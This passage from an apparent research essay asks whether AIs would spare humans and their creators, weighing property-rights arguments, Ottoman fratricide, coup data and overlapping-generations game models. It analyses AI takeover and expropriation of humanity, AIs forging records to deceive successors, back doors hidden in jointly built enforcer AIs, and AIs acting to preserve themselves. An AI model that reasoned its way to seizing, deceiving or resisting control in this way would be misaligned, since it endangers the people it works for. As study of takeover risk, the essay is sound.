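In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan objected that the A AIs, unlike the humans, still work. The line between those who produce something and those who produce nothing is obvious, so the C AIs could cut out the second group without touching the first. Assadi replied that once B and C AIs do everything better, the A AIs will have savings but no work, just as the humans do now, so a rule that the useless may be liquidated would be bad for them too.

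This argument improves on the story about short people, because an AI needs only to fear that the same rule will be applied again, this time to itself. The short people had to fear that the violence would spread in some unpredictable direction.

The reply assumes that AI keeps improving after it has overtaken humans. Filan thought this plausible but wondered what would happen once no better AI was possible. Assadi suggested that fashions would keep changing, so the AIs best at making one kind of bracelet might not be best at making the next. This seems a weak reason for a lasting fear, since a very capable AI could presumably learn to make the new bracelet. Assadi also suggested that AIs might want to retire, but did not base his argument on this. Filan pointed out that developers would rather build AIs with no such wish.

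Filan also objected that AIs might escape obsolescence because they are easier to upgrade than humans. Engineers can design an AI with upgrades in mind, keep a record of its training and examine all of its artificial neurons, none of which is possible with an evolved brain. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too, perhaps as emulations. Upgrading a human might cost far more than upgrading an AI, but humans with a lot of property at stake could afford to pay more.

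Upgrades may save the humans who accept them, but they could leave the rest worse off. If every AI and every upgraded human can stay employed, the only idle owners left will be people who refused the upgrade, and the AIs would have no reason to expect to end up in the same position.

Assadi expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to align. He wants property rights as protection for later, when the values of AIs may have drifted, though he grants that his proposal would have little point if alignment stayed reliable forever.

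### A strike on behalf of the humans

The best possible AIs will never be obsolete, so the fear that restrains the A AIs does not restrain them. If they are certain to break the rule one day, the AIs before them may see less point in keeping it. Filan gave an example in which AIs that nothing will surpass do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent, and humans do none.

Assadi answered that if the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker AIs would expect to be next and would go on a general strike, refusing to work for the same wages. The best AIs might survive the strike, but it could still make the robbery unprofitable. Suppose humans own 1 per cent of everything, and wealth is roughly proportional to work done. If the weaker AIs permanently did 2.5 per cent less work, output would fall by 1 per cent, and the best AIs would have gained little or nothing.

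In such an economy, an AI can have a selfish reason to spare humans even if *q* is zero for that AI. It doesn't fear a successor, but it depends on others that do. Because of their fear, it would lose more by robbing humans, which lowers *c* in the sparing condition, perhaps below zero.

Filan replied that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors cannot copy themselves onto captured land, so conquest would tempt AIs more. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their computers first, since computers are much easier to wreck than land. Filan expected owners to guard computers better as they became more valuable. Assadi thought the trend had gone the other way, since early computers were kept in locked rooms, while he had often dropped his own. They agreed to leave the question open.

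Assadi then argued that some jobs may always suit small, simple models, so the best AIs would end up having to rebuild any they killed. But this argument may undermine the case for a strike, because workers that the economy will always need will never become obsolete and so have no reason to strike for the humans. The strike depends on workers who are hard to replace today and expect to be useless later. The best AIs might also rebuild the small models without any interest in property, in which case the new models wouldn't strike.

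### Taking eggs from a hen

All of this assumes that AIs would see humans as owners like themselves, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, another page in the online supplement to their book, argues that AIs need not think another AI a thief for robbing humans, just as nobody thinks a man is a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. It says AIs could consistently respect one another's property while giving humans no rights, and that they would all do better this way than by treating humans as the owners of most of the Earth.

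The page compares a legal order that leaves humans in charge to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The people are supposed to obey whatever option the mice run across on a board. It is easy to predict that the mice will end up with little or no power, though nobody could predict the date of the revolution. Fear of being next is weakest when, as here, the powerless own most of what there is to take.

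Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AIs may not need to judge one another by past behaviour. One AI might inspect another's mind to check whether it intends to steal. AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read, or build a third AI together that both trust to represent them. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. If AIs can read one another's intentions directly, they learn nothing new from how one of them treated humans, and Δ is zero.

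Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans, but not perfectly. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves. One side might hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer, or "treaty bot", and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect the bot. As long as AIs have to predict one another partly from past conduct, precedents will matter. He also mentions "acausal" coordination, which happens without communication, but finds its significance unclear.

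The point about less sophisticated parties is his strongest. Two C AIs may be able to read each other's minds, but an A AI probably cannot read a C AI's mind, just as a human cannot. The A AIs, whose fear is supposed to protect humans, would still have to judge the C AIs by their conduct.

Assadi follows Grace in arguing that humans do not trade with animals mainly because they cannot communicate with them. People could hire ants to clean the insides of pipes if the ants could understand the offer. Filan thought that an advanced AI might see humans the same way, because they could not understand whatever had replaced the joint-stock company. Assadi replied that a man selling ice cream on a beach does not understand how Amazon works either, yet Amazon does not take his cart. He trades at the level he understands, and Amazon leaves him alone because both grew up within the same system of property.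 However, the ice cream seller also has police, courts and a vote, none of which Amazon designed.

Filan then raised the case of pigs, which is close to a direct test of the argument from successors. Pigs do not want to die, and humans may soon be to AIs as pigs are to humans. If fear of a successor made agents kinder to the weak, we would expect people to be giving up pork, but they aren't.

Assadi replied that animals do not observe any rule against killing either. Filan pointed out that the argument never required them to. Under the argument, AIs will respect humans because of what stronger AIs might do to them, whatever the humans are like. Filan seems to be right, although humans who killed AIs would obviously be more dangerous to spare.

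Assadi also replied that most people have never thought about how future AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will know from the start that more AIs are coming. People who work on AI risk have thought about it, and Filan's impression is that they are more likely to be vegetarian than the general population, but that most still aren't. Assadi said that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian.

This is weak evidence against the argument, because one person who gives up pork does almost nothing to change how humanity treats pigs. But an AI that is one of millions would have just as little influence over how AIs treat humans. If the others are going to rob the humans anyway, an AI that refuses to join in gets none of the property and is still subject to the precedent.

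### How broadly people read a seizure

An AI that robs humans can accurately be described as robbing owners, robbing the useless, or robbing beings that are not AIs. If other AIs see it as robbing owners, all of them have something to fear. If they see it as robbing the useless, only those that expect to be useless do. If they see it as robbing beings that are not AIs, none of them do. The historical cases Assadi relies on give some idea of which description onlookers tend to choose.

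His example of a catastrophe is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost nearly 60 per cent of their people. The First World War and the civil war must have caused some of this. More importantly, the Bolsheviks attacked private property in general, so nobody had to guess how far the precedent extended. War Communism is therefore evidence of what can happen when all property loses protection, but not of whether robbing one idle group would cause that wider loss.

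Alaska is a better match, though the example is hypothetical. Assadi puts the state's wealth, apart from federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money, which would come to about $3,000 for each of the other Americans. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because it would destroy trust in property. Someone who owns $300,000 should refuse the $3,000 if accepting it raised the chance of losing everything by more than 1 percentage point. But Americans would see the robbery as a threat to their own property because Alaskans are so much like them. Filan made the same point, saying he was in much the same position as an Alaskan.

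When a clear line separates robbers from victims, people have often assumed that a seizure doesn't threaten other property. White Americans held other people in slavery for generations while their own property remained secure. Abolition then eliminated a whole category of legal property, mostly without compensation, and the owners of farms and factories did not conclude that theirs would be next.

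The Cherokee case is mixed. According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson's policy was to get Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed much less land, and then to acquire most of their remaining land. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government modelled on that of the United States. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties with the Cherokees and expelled them.

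Assadi regards taking the Cherokees' land as irrational, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the wars against them grew costlier. Those effects were real, but they came from people who resembled the victims, and white farmers did not start to worry about the titles to their own land. The Cherokees had also adopted American methods and made agreements with the US government, which is much of what Assadi recommends for humans and AIs, and they still lost their land.

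Filan also drew the lesson that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. If each of many AIs has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing property, one may eventually do so, and the others then have less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed its settlers.

Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which total expropriation benefited the people who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by his account its people had lost most of their technology by the time Europeans arrived around 1800. They had no government that could negotiate. Colonists killed many of them in a short war and deported the survivors, who gradually died out. Assadi calls the Tasmanians basically extinct, apart from a small population descended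 from Tasmanian women and seal hunters. The colonists had no reason to think that seizing the island would put their own farms at risk.

Assadi gives two reasons why the case of AIs and humans would differ from that of Europeans and Tasmanians. The gap in capability between Europeans and Tasmanians was enormous, and the two groups had never shared a system of property. Filan notes that the gap between AIs and humans will presumably become that large one day. Assadi expects AIs and humans to have lived under the same laws for a long time by then.

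These cases fit Grace's warning better than Assadi's conclusion. People on the safe side of a clear line have often robbed those on the other side without fearing for themselves. But an A AI can expect to become useless itself, unlike the white farmers, who did not expect to become Cherokees. Humans would therefore be safest if some AIs had retired on their savings before anyone proposed robbing the idle. The proposal would then threaten AIs as well as humans, and would be harder to present as a dispute between the two.

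Giving AIs rights could also weaken the division between them and humans. Assadi notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. In 1804, after Haiti's slaves won their freedom, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there. AIs would have less reason to treat all humans as a common enemy if they owned property instead of being held as property.

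### An AI with no peers

Every version of this argument requires several agents that depend on one another. Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible that a single AI will gain an early lead and take control of the world, though they think it is hard to say whether one will. They count any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as a single AI, so a million copies working towards the same end would be one. Several AIs could also become one by merging or building a joint successor.

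Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain an AI like this. If it can do everything it needs by itself, it does not have to preserve the economy, and nobody is left to draw a lesson from what it does. He told Filan that a tightly coordinated society of AIs that quickly outgrew everyone else would be similarly dangerous.

How likely this is depends partly on whether AI research can speed itself up. Assadi measures this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1. He thought there was about an even chance that *r* had been above 1 in recent years. But recent progress had also drawn on growing supplies of computing power and data, which would not grow fast enough during a sudden acceleration, so he put the chance of such an acceleration at 5 to 10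 per cent. He gave a similar figure for the risk of human extinction or enslavement if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

A single AI may build successors that it cannot fully control, so *q* need not be zero. But it has no fellow owners to alarm and no workers who might strike. Any precedent it set could influence its successors only if they knew what it had done or reasoned in a similar way. Several AIs could also merge into one, even after a century of respecting human property because they feared one another, and they would then lose that reason to respect it.

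## Rulers who killed or spared their rivals

Unlike the colonists of Tasmania, a prince who fought his brothers for a throne had reason to fear that, if he lost, the winner would do to him what he had planned to do to them. Ruling families are therefore a better place to look for evidence that one victor's conduct affects the next one's. Ottoman sultans killed their brothers for more than two centuries and then largely stopped.

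### How killing brothers became law

Earlier Turkish states treated the throne as the common property of the ruling family, so every son of a ruler had an equal claim. When a ruler died, his sons usually fought until one was left, or they divided the state. The legal historian Ekinci writes in *Fratricide in Ottoman Law* that the Ottomans blamed this custom for the collapse of those states and decided that killing some princes was better than dividing the empire.

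At first, Ottoman sultans killed relatives who had rebelled or plotted with an enemy. After Sultan Murad I died at the Battle of Kosovo in 1389, the commanders who put his son Bayezid I on the throne pressed him to kill his brother Yakub, who had not rebelled. After Bayezid was defeated in 1402, four of his sons fought one another for eleven years, and the state nearly broke up. Mehmed II, who died in 1481, later wrote the practice into his legal code, which allowed whichever of his descendants gained the throne to kill his brothers for the common good. He added that most religious scholars approved, but nobody knows which scholars he meant or whether he asked them.

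Jurists who defended the code called a sultan's killing of an innocent prince a precaution, not a punishment. They argued that by the time a prince rebelled, he would have soldiers and foreign allies, and it would be too late to stop him easily. They also cited a standard case in Islamic law, in which an enemy army advances behind Muslim captives. The defenders may shoot the captives, because otherwise the enemy will kill the captives along with everyone else. Critics reply that the law presumes people innocent, and that the harm a peaceful prince might do is imaginary.

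Another defence was that the victims would have killed their rivals if they had won. They probably would have, partly because of the practice itself. A prince who expects the winner to kill him has little to lose by rebelling. In 1481 Prince Jem offered to divide the empire with his elder brother, Bayezid II, who refused. Ekinci suggests that Jem then fought partly because he feared for his life. A precedent for killing can sustain itself in this way, because it makes the surviving princes more dangerous and so makes killing them seem more prudent.

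By the usual count, the Ottoman dynasty killed 60 princes. Sixteen had rebelled and seven had shown signs of planning to. The dynasty killed the other 37 as a precaution. Of the 60, 44 died in the sixteenth century. The number killed depended partly on how many brothers a new sultan had, so this does not mean that sultans had become more ruthless. Murad III killed five brothers when he took the throne and his son Mehmed III killed 19, while Suleiman the Magnificent and Selim II had no younger brothers to kill.

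A sultan who followed the practice rarely suffered from it himself, because he was dead by the time his heir killed the younger sons. Murad III killed his five brothers, and his heir, Mehmed III, later killed 19 of Murad's other sons. If a sultan cared about all his sons, *L* in the sparing condition was large, and he had a strong motive to end the practice if he could.

### The brother Ahmed I did not kill

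Mehmed III executed his eldest surviving son in June 1603 on suspicion of plotting to take the throne, and died suddenly that December. The only males left in the dynasty were Ahmed, who was 13, and his half-brother Mustafa, who was about four. Ahmed became sultan and let Mustafa live.

Ahmed seems to have spared Mustafa more because he needed an heir than out of mercy. *A Queen-Mother at Work* (Börekçi, 2020) quotes dispatches from Francesco Contarini, the Venetian ambassador in Istanbul. Ahmed said that he wanted to cherish Mustafa like a son. But Ahmed was sickly and childless, and Contarini concluded that his advisers wanted to keep a spare heir until he had children. In September 1604, Contarini saw Mustafa travelling with the sultan's mother and compared him to a little sheep that would soon go to the butcher.

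Ahmed's first son, Osman, was born that November, but Ahmed still did not kill Mustafa. Ekinci lists several possible reasons. The killing of 19 princes in 1595 had outraged the public. Ahmed may have feared that his sons would die young. Mustafa may have been mentally ill and therefore seemed harmless. In one story, Ahmed tried several times to have him killed, fell ill each time and took this as a sign from God. None of these reasons concerns how a later sultan might treat Ahmed's own family, so even if Ahmed set a precedent, there is no sign that he meant to.

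When Ahmed died in 1617, his brother Mustafa became sultan ahead of Ahmed's sons, the first time a sultan's brother had succeeded in place of a son. Historians disagree about who arranged it. *The Second Ottoman Empire*, a book by the historian Baki Tezcan, credits the chief jurist, Esad Efendi, according to a summary titled *A Second Ottoman Empire*. Ekinci doubts this because Osman later let Esad keep his title and married his daughter, which would be a strange way to treat the man who had kept him off the throne.

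Ekinci finds it more likely that Kösem, the mother of three of Ahmed's younger sons, had a part in it. She probably feared that Osman, their half-brother, would kill them if he became sultan, whereas Mustafa would not see them as a threat. If this is right, her expectation that Osman would follow the old precedent helped to end the practice of killing brothers.

Mustafa reigned for only three months before the court replaced him with Osman II. Two of the next sultans went back to killing brothers. Osman wanted to kill one before leaving on a military campaign. Esad refused to issue a legal opinion allowing it, so Osman got one from another senior judge. Murad IV, who became sultan in 1623, also killed brothers when he left the capital to fight. Mehmed IV, who became sultan in 1648, spared his brothers throughout his reign. After his removal in 1687, the oldest male in the dynasty succeeded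 him, although Mehmed had adult sons. Succession by seniority continued, and the constitution of 1876 made it law. Ekinci counts only one killing of a prince in the eighteenth century, and adds that a new sultan executed a former one early in the nineteenth.

Sparing the princes meant little more than leaving them alive. They were confined to a part of the palace known as the Cage, and it was widely accepted that they could not have children.

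### Example or lower cost?

Seniority gave a prince a reason to wait, since he would probably become sultan if he lived long enough. This made him less dangerous and gave the sultan less reason to kill him. Seniority also meant a sultan's sons would one day depend on the mercy of a brother or cousin whom the sultan had spared. Ekinci describes seniority as both a cause and a result of the end of the killings.

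However, sparing a brother had already become less dangerous before Ahmed became sultan. For most of the sixteenth century, princes governed provinces, where they could gather soldiers and supporters. Mehmed III's sons were too young to govern and stayed in the palace, as did later princes. A boy in the palace could not raise an army, so *c* was much lower in 1603 than it had been for earlier sultans.

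The later killings also follow changes in *c*. While Osman and Murad were in the capital, they left their brothers alive. They had brothers killed only when they were about to leave, which was when soldiers could most easily put a brother on the throne. Once sultans stopped going on campaign, the killings nearly stopped. Power was also moving from the sultan to the grand vizier and other officials, who did not need a proven warrior on the throne. If Ahmed's example had restrained his successors, it is hard to see why it would have done so only when they were at home.

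By sparing Mustafa, Ahmed left an adult brother who could be enthroned in 1617, which allowed succession by seniority to begin then. But this happened because Mustafa was still alive, not because anyone wanted to copy Ahmed.

Henry Blount, an English traveller who was in the empire between 1634 and 1636, thought sparing Mustafa had been a disaster. Ekinci reports that Blount traced the murder of Ahmed's son Osman II in 1622 to Ahmed's mercy. The janissaries, the sultan's elite infantry, were unhappy with Osman, and they could kill him and put Mustafa back on the throne because Mustafa was still alive. Blount thought this let the soldiers "taste the Bloud Royall", and that they never respected the dynasty again.

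Blount probably gave Ahmed too much of the blame, because the army was already strong enough to threaten a sultan and was looking for replacements before Ahmed spared Mustafa. Börekçi describes military revolts in the capital in 1600, 1601 and 1603, under Mehmed III, who had killed all 19 of his brothers. Soldiers twice threatened to depose him, and in 1603 they made him watch the beheading of two of his most powerful courtiers. The English ambassador heard that they might replace him with one of his sons. An Ottoman chronicler wrote that they wanted to enthrone the chief jurist, who was not a member of the dynasty.

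Ekinci also thinks killing princes largely explains why the empire lasted more than 600 years. But more than 270 of those years came after Mehmed IV took the throne, and very few princes were killed in that time.

### Murdered kings and repeated coups

Judging whether killing leads to more killing requires evidence from more than one dynasty. In *Killing Kings* (2011), the criminologist Manuel Eisner examined the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. The University of Cambridge reported that 22 per cent died violently, counting accidents and battles, and 15 per cent were murdered. That is about one murder for every 100 years of rule, so a king who reigned for 15 years had roughly a one-in-seven chance of being murdered. The most common motive was to take the throne, followed by conflict with a neighbouring ruler, and then revenge or another personal grievance.

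The murder rate fell considerably over the period, as we would expect if each peaceful succession made the next more likely to be peaceful. But stronger states, better guards and clearer rules of inheritance could have produced the same decline even if no king learned from how another had treated his rivals.

The same problem affects any count of repeated violence. Suppose that half of all countries are weak and have a 10 per cent chance of a coup each year, that the other half are strong and have a 1 per cent chance, and that one coup has no effect on the next. A country that had a coup last year is probably one of the weak ones, so its average chance of another this year is 9.2 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent for a country that had none. Coups would appear to cause more coups, even though the difference comes entirely from the weakness of some states.

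John Londregan and Keith Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, tried to separate the two effects using data from 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. Poverty made coups much more likely. Because coups might also make countries poorer, the study allowed for influence in both directions. They found that, even after this adjustment, a coup made further coups more likely. They found little evidence that coups slowed income growth, so further poverty is unlikely to explain the repetition.

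The Globalist, an online magazine, cites a study in which each doubling of income per head reduced the chance of a successful military coup by 40 to 70 per cent, depending on the region. A politically powerful army, weak courts or a long-running ethnic conflict can also cause both an earlier coup and a later one, but these are harder to measure than income. If the adjustment for income missed any of them, it would leave the effect of one coup on the next overestimated.

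Foreign pressure may also limit the damage that a bad precedent does. Before 1990, leaders who took power in a coup usually kept it for a long time. Most coups that succeeded between 1991 and 2001 led to competitive elections within five years, and the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to change.

Londregan and Poole's result is the best statistical evidence here that seizing power itself affects later seizures. It does not show that sparing the loser helps, because they compare countries that had a coup with countries that did not. Δ compares two agents who have both taken power, one that kills those it defeated and one that spares them.

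To measure Δ, a historian would have to compare usurpers in similar kingdoms who killed their defeated rivals with usurpers who did not, and count how many in each group were killed by the next usurper. *The Killing Game* (Egorov and Sonin, 2005) uses a mathematical model of fights for a throne to predict that executions come in runs, so a ruler who kills the previous one is more likely to be killed in turn. The model also predicts more killing where only a few people can compete for the throne, as in a dynasty. The Ottoman record fits this second prediction. Even if executions do come in runs, they could have a common cause, as a run of coups could.

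### Brothers and makers

These rulers killed competitors for the same throne, not their makers. A sultan's brother could take everything from him, so *c* could be as large as the sultan's life and empire. Humans might be a much smaller danger to an AI that had already defeated them, and keeping them alive might use less than a billionth of its resources. So even if setting an example for successors gave a sultan too little reason to spare his brother, it could give an AI enough reason to spare humans.

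But rulers and their rivals were also near equals, which gave rulers a reason for mercy that an AI would not have. A spared prince could become sultan and have power over the children of the man who had spared him, as Mustafa did, whereas humans are unlikely to become an AI's successors.

A sultan could ask his heir to spare rivals, but he could not choose what the heir would want. Mehmed I's will asked his son Murad II to spare Murad's brothers. Murad held two in custody and left a third, Mustafa, as governor of a province, but had Mustafa killed when he tried to rebel. Bayezid II made a similar request of Selim I, who gave his brother Korkut a province to govern. Some officials and soldiers then wrote to Korkut offering their support, and he promised to raise their pay if he became sultan. Selim saw the letter and had Korkut executed in 1513. An AI with complete control over its successor's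 goals would not have to rely on a request, or on its successor's memory of how it had behaved.

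## A game in which each generation judges the last

Mehmed I and Bayezid II could only ask their heirs to be merciful, and nobody was prepared to punish an heir who refused. Economists have studied how to provide for old age, a gentler problem with the same structure, and found a rule that generations of selfish people can keep without outside enforcement.

Cigno, an economist, quotes Paul Samuelson's classic statement of the problem. People work for about 45 years and then live for another 15 without producing anything. If nothing they make can be stored, Robinson Crusoe, living alone, would die as soon as he retired. In a society, new generations keep arriving, so the young could feed the old. But by the time the young retire, the people they fed will be dead and unable to repay them, and they will depend on workers who owe them nothing.

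In *Charity* (1975), Peter Hammond asked whether such giving is altruism or "cooperative egoism". Much of the later work relies on a chain of rewards and penalties running from one generation to the next. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), the game theorist Ken Binmore traces the underlying idea to David Hume, who thought people return favours because they foresee what will happen if they refuse.

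Binmore also describes a version of the pension problem with mothers and daughters. Each woman bakes two loaves when she is young and none when she is old. Bread does not keep, and she would rather eat one loaf in each half of her life than two in the first half. If she eats both, her old mother cannot punish her. But suppose every daughter feeds her mother only if her mother followed this rule when she was young. Then a woman who lets a deserving mother starve will go hungry when she is old, because her own daughter will not feed her.

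### Sparing as a rule

In this version of the game, survival replaces bread. Humans build an AI called Alpha, Alpha builds Beta, Beta builds Gamma, and each AI becomes able to destroy its creator. An AI breaks the rule if it destroys a creator that had not broken the rule. Humans count as having kept the rule.

| What Alpha did to humanity | What Beta did to Alpha | Has Beta broken the rule? |
|---|---|---|
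| Spared it | Spared it | No |
| Spared it | Destroyed it | Yes |
| Destroyed it | Spared it | No |
| Destroyed it | Destroyed it | No |

*Evolution of Individual Preferences and Persistence of Family Rules* (Cigno, Gioffré and Luporini, 2019) models the relationship between grown children and their parents in the same way. Everyone in the model is selfish. A "deviator" is someone who neglects a dutiful parent. Someone who neglects a deviator has done nothing wrong and can still expect attention in old age.

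Let *c* be 1 and *L* be 10, and suppose that all later AIs spare creators that kept the rule and destroy those that broke it, so Δ is 1. If Alpha thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it will face a powerful successor whose goals it has not fixed, destroying humanity saves Alpha 1 but brings an expected loss of 0.2 × 1 × 10 = 2. Alpha does better to spare humanity. If the chance is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.5, and Alpha does better to destroy humanity. The two options are equal at 0.1.

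The threat is credible because Beta gains by carrying it out. If Alpha has destroyed humanity, Beta can destroy Alpha, avoid the loss it would take by sparing Alpha, and still expect Gamma to spare it. Beta does not have to care about the dead humans. Turchin's letter had no punisher of this kind.

However, Beta's motive to punish is only as large as *c*. If sparing Alpha took a billionth of what Beta has, Beta would forgive a rule-breaker that was even slightly useful, and Δ would shrink towards zero. Binmore's game avoids this because a daughter who feeds an undeserving mother also breaks the rule. If the AIs' rule were equally strict, Beta would face an expected loss of 2 for sparing a rule-breaking Alpha. But Gamma would then have to destroy Beta for sparing its creator, which is an odd requirement in a rule about sparing creators.

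Alpha's punishment might also be mild. Binmore observes that members of a group tend to punish one another mildly, since anyone could be next. His extreme example is Napoleon's exile to Elba, and he adds that any ruler may be overthrown. With *q* at 0.2, a punishment deters Alpha only if it takes more than 5 from Alpha, half of what Alpha would lose by being destroyed.

Alpha could also try to buy a pardon. It would lose 10 if Beta destroyed it, and Beta would be better off sparing it in return for only a little more than 1. Cigno and colleagues consider a similar deal, in which parents pay their children for attention. They expect the children to form a cartel and charge so much that the parents gain nothing. If Beta could likewise demand almost everything Alpha would gain from a pardon, Alpha would lose nearly 10, and that prospect would deter it almost as well as destruction.

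### What Alpha gets in return

A successor that follows Alpha's example exactly will treat Alpha no better than Alpha treated humans. Suppose Alpha keeps people alive in a shelter and takes everything else. Beta can then keep Alpha running on one small computer, take everything else, and still follow the rule. An AI that wants only paper clips would regard this as almost as bad as being destroyed, so *L*, the difference between being destroyed and being spared, would be close to zero.

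This is a problem for the earlier estimates, which set *c* at a billionth of the AI's resources and *L* at all of them. They assume that Alpha gives humans a tiny share and that its successors leave Alpha nearly everything.

A stricter rule would require each AI to leave its creator everything the creator already had. This is closer to Assadi's property rights than to sparing, and it makes *c* much larger. If each generation controls ten times as much as its creator, Alpha gives up 1 to protect 10, Beta gives up 10 to protect 100, and the figures in the example make sense. If each generation controlled only as much as its creator, *c* would equal *L*, and *q* × Δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

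### The last generation

The pension game has no final generation. The folk theorem, a more general result that several game theorists worked out independently in the early 1950s, also concerns players who meet repeatedly with no final round. If they are patient, expect to keep meeting and can easily watch one another, any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

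Michihiro Kandori's *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (1992) showed that the theorem still holds approximately for players with limited lives, if they live long enough and overlap for long enough. Jacques Cremer's *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) showed that people cooperate more when they belong to an organisation that never ends. It also showed that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, because they have most of their careers ahead of them and so have more to lose by shirking.

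AIs may not have long to reward and punish one another. A successor can destroy its creator only once, and the creator cannot retaliate afterwards. Their game is therefore more like the one with the loaves, in which each generation makes a single choice.

If everyone knows that Gamma will be the last AI, the rule fails from the end backwards.

1. Gamma has no successor to fear, so it destroys Beta whatever Beta has done.
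2. Beta foresees this. Sparing Alpha would gain it nothing, so it destroys Alpha.
3. Alpha foresees this too, and destroys humanity.

Adding a thousand generations makes the argument longer but doesn't change how it ends.

Uncertainty about whether there will be a successor can stop the unravelling. If *q* is 0.2 for every AI, the chance that at least three more generations follow Alpha is 0.008. But each AI still has a 0.2 chance of a successor when it chooses, which is enough to keep the game from unravelling.

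The rule may fail if an AI could become certain that it is the last, because such an AI would destroy its creator regardless. If Alpha thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beta will be certain of this, Δ falls to 0.7. At 50 per cent, with *q* at 0.2, Alpha no longer gains anything by sparing humanity. Beta might become certain because no better AI was possible, as Filan suggested, or because it had learned to fix its successors' goals.

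Even without a last generation, each AI depends on the motives of those that come after it. In the model by Cigno and colleagues, a couple will look after their parents only if they expect their own children to do the same, and the children's choice depends on what they expect of their children. The couple cannot be sure what their children will do, because they do not know whom their children will marry. Each child's taste for attention in old age is the average of its parents' tastes, so one indifferent spouse can weaken the rule of looking after parents in later generations. Some families keep the rule while others do not, and it may lapse for several generations and then return.

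An AI could be like the indifferent spouse. Salib gives the example of an AI that would gladly give way to a successor with the same priorities. Its *L* is close to zero, so it would have little reason to spare its creator. If Alpha expects to build such an AI, Alpha also loses its reason to spare humanity. Later AIs could follow the rule again, as later generations do in some of the families, but that would be too late to save humanity.

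### What Gamma has to know

If Beta has destroyed Alpha, Gamma cannot judge Beta by that act alone. Beta may have murdered an AI that kept the rule or punished one that broke it. To find out, Gamma has to know what Alpha did to humanity, and a much later AI might need the whole history.

This requirement is severe. *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (V. Bhaskar, 1998) studies the pension problem when people have imperfect information about the past. Even mild limits on what they know make it impossible to sustain any transfers to the old, unless people choose partly at random.

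Suppose humanity creates Alpha, Alpha creates Beta, and Beta creates Gamma, and each AI can see only how its creator treated the creator before it. Gamma cannot tell a justified punishment from murder, so it will destroy Beta if Beta destroyed Alpha. If Alpha has destroyed humanity, Beta could avoid a loss of 1 by destroying Alpha, but it would then face an expected loss of 2 from Gamma. Beta therefore spares Alpha. Alpha can work this out in advance, so it destroys humanity and escapes punishment.

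A longer memory does not help if it is still limited. Suppose each AI can see the last five acts. Gamma cannot see the oldest act that Beta can see, so that act does not affect how Gamma will treat Beta, and Beta has no reason to consider it. Every AI ignores the oldest act it can see for the same reason, so in practice each considers only the last four. The same argument then reduces four to three, and so on until every AI ignores the past.

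Random choice can solve this problem, though the solution is fragile. Suppose Gamma always spares a Beta that spared its creator, and tosses a coin to decide whether to spare one that did not. Δ is then 0.5. With *q* at 0.2, Beta expects to lose 1 by destroying Alpha, exactly as much as it saves. Beta does equally well either way, so it is willing to apply Gamma's rule to Alpha, and the same is true of every other AI in the chain. Bhaskar found that mixed strategies, which are plans that include some randomness, can sustain transfers even when people know very little.

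But they fail once each person's preferences vary slightly and at random. Rational players can then reach only an outcome with no transfers. In the game with AIs, Beta spares Alpha if it would lose 0.99 by doing so, and destroys Alpha if it would lose 1.01. What Alpha did to humanity makes no difference, so Δ is zero.

In *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, Kiho Yoon (2001) also found that cooperation fails in certain classes of games if newcomers can see only recent history. In *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, Lagunoff and Matsui (2001) examined how memory and communication affect organisations whose new members did not witness earlier events. An AI could keep a complete archive, so forged records may threaten cooperation more than forgetting does.

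Alpha has a motive to forge proof that it kept the rule. If the forgery would fool Beta half the time, Δ is 0.5, and with *q* at 0.2, Alpha gains nothing by sparing humanity.

Beta has a motive to forge proof that Alpha broke the rule. It could then destroy an innocent Alpha, and Gamma would mistake the murder for a punishment. Any surviving humans would be evidence against Beta's story, so Beta would have a reason to kill them too, even though Alpha had spared them.

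If the record is missing, later AIs have to presume either that a creator kept the rule or that it broke it. The first presumption will lead every rule-breaker to erase the evidence of what it did. The second will lead a successor that wants to destroy its creator to erase the evidence of the creator's innocence. Neither presumption is safe as long as the AI that stands to gain from the erasure also controls the record.

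Independent records of how each generation treats its creators would help. Villagers keep such a record when they gossip about who looks after their parents. Other AIs could keep one for Alpha and Beta, provided that neither could corrupt all of them. A successor that shared its creator's decision procedure might need no record, but the rule in this game doesn't assume a shared procedure.

### Other rules the AIs could follow

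Even with a perfect record and no last generation, the AIs might not spare their creators. If every AI expects its successor to destroy it whatever it does, Δ is zero, so an AI that spares its creator loses 1 and gains nothing. Every AI then destroys its creator, and none can do better by being the first to stop. Similarly, every woman in Binmore's game might eat both loaves and go hungry in old age.

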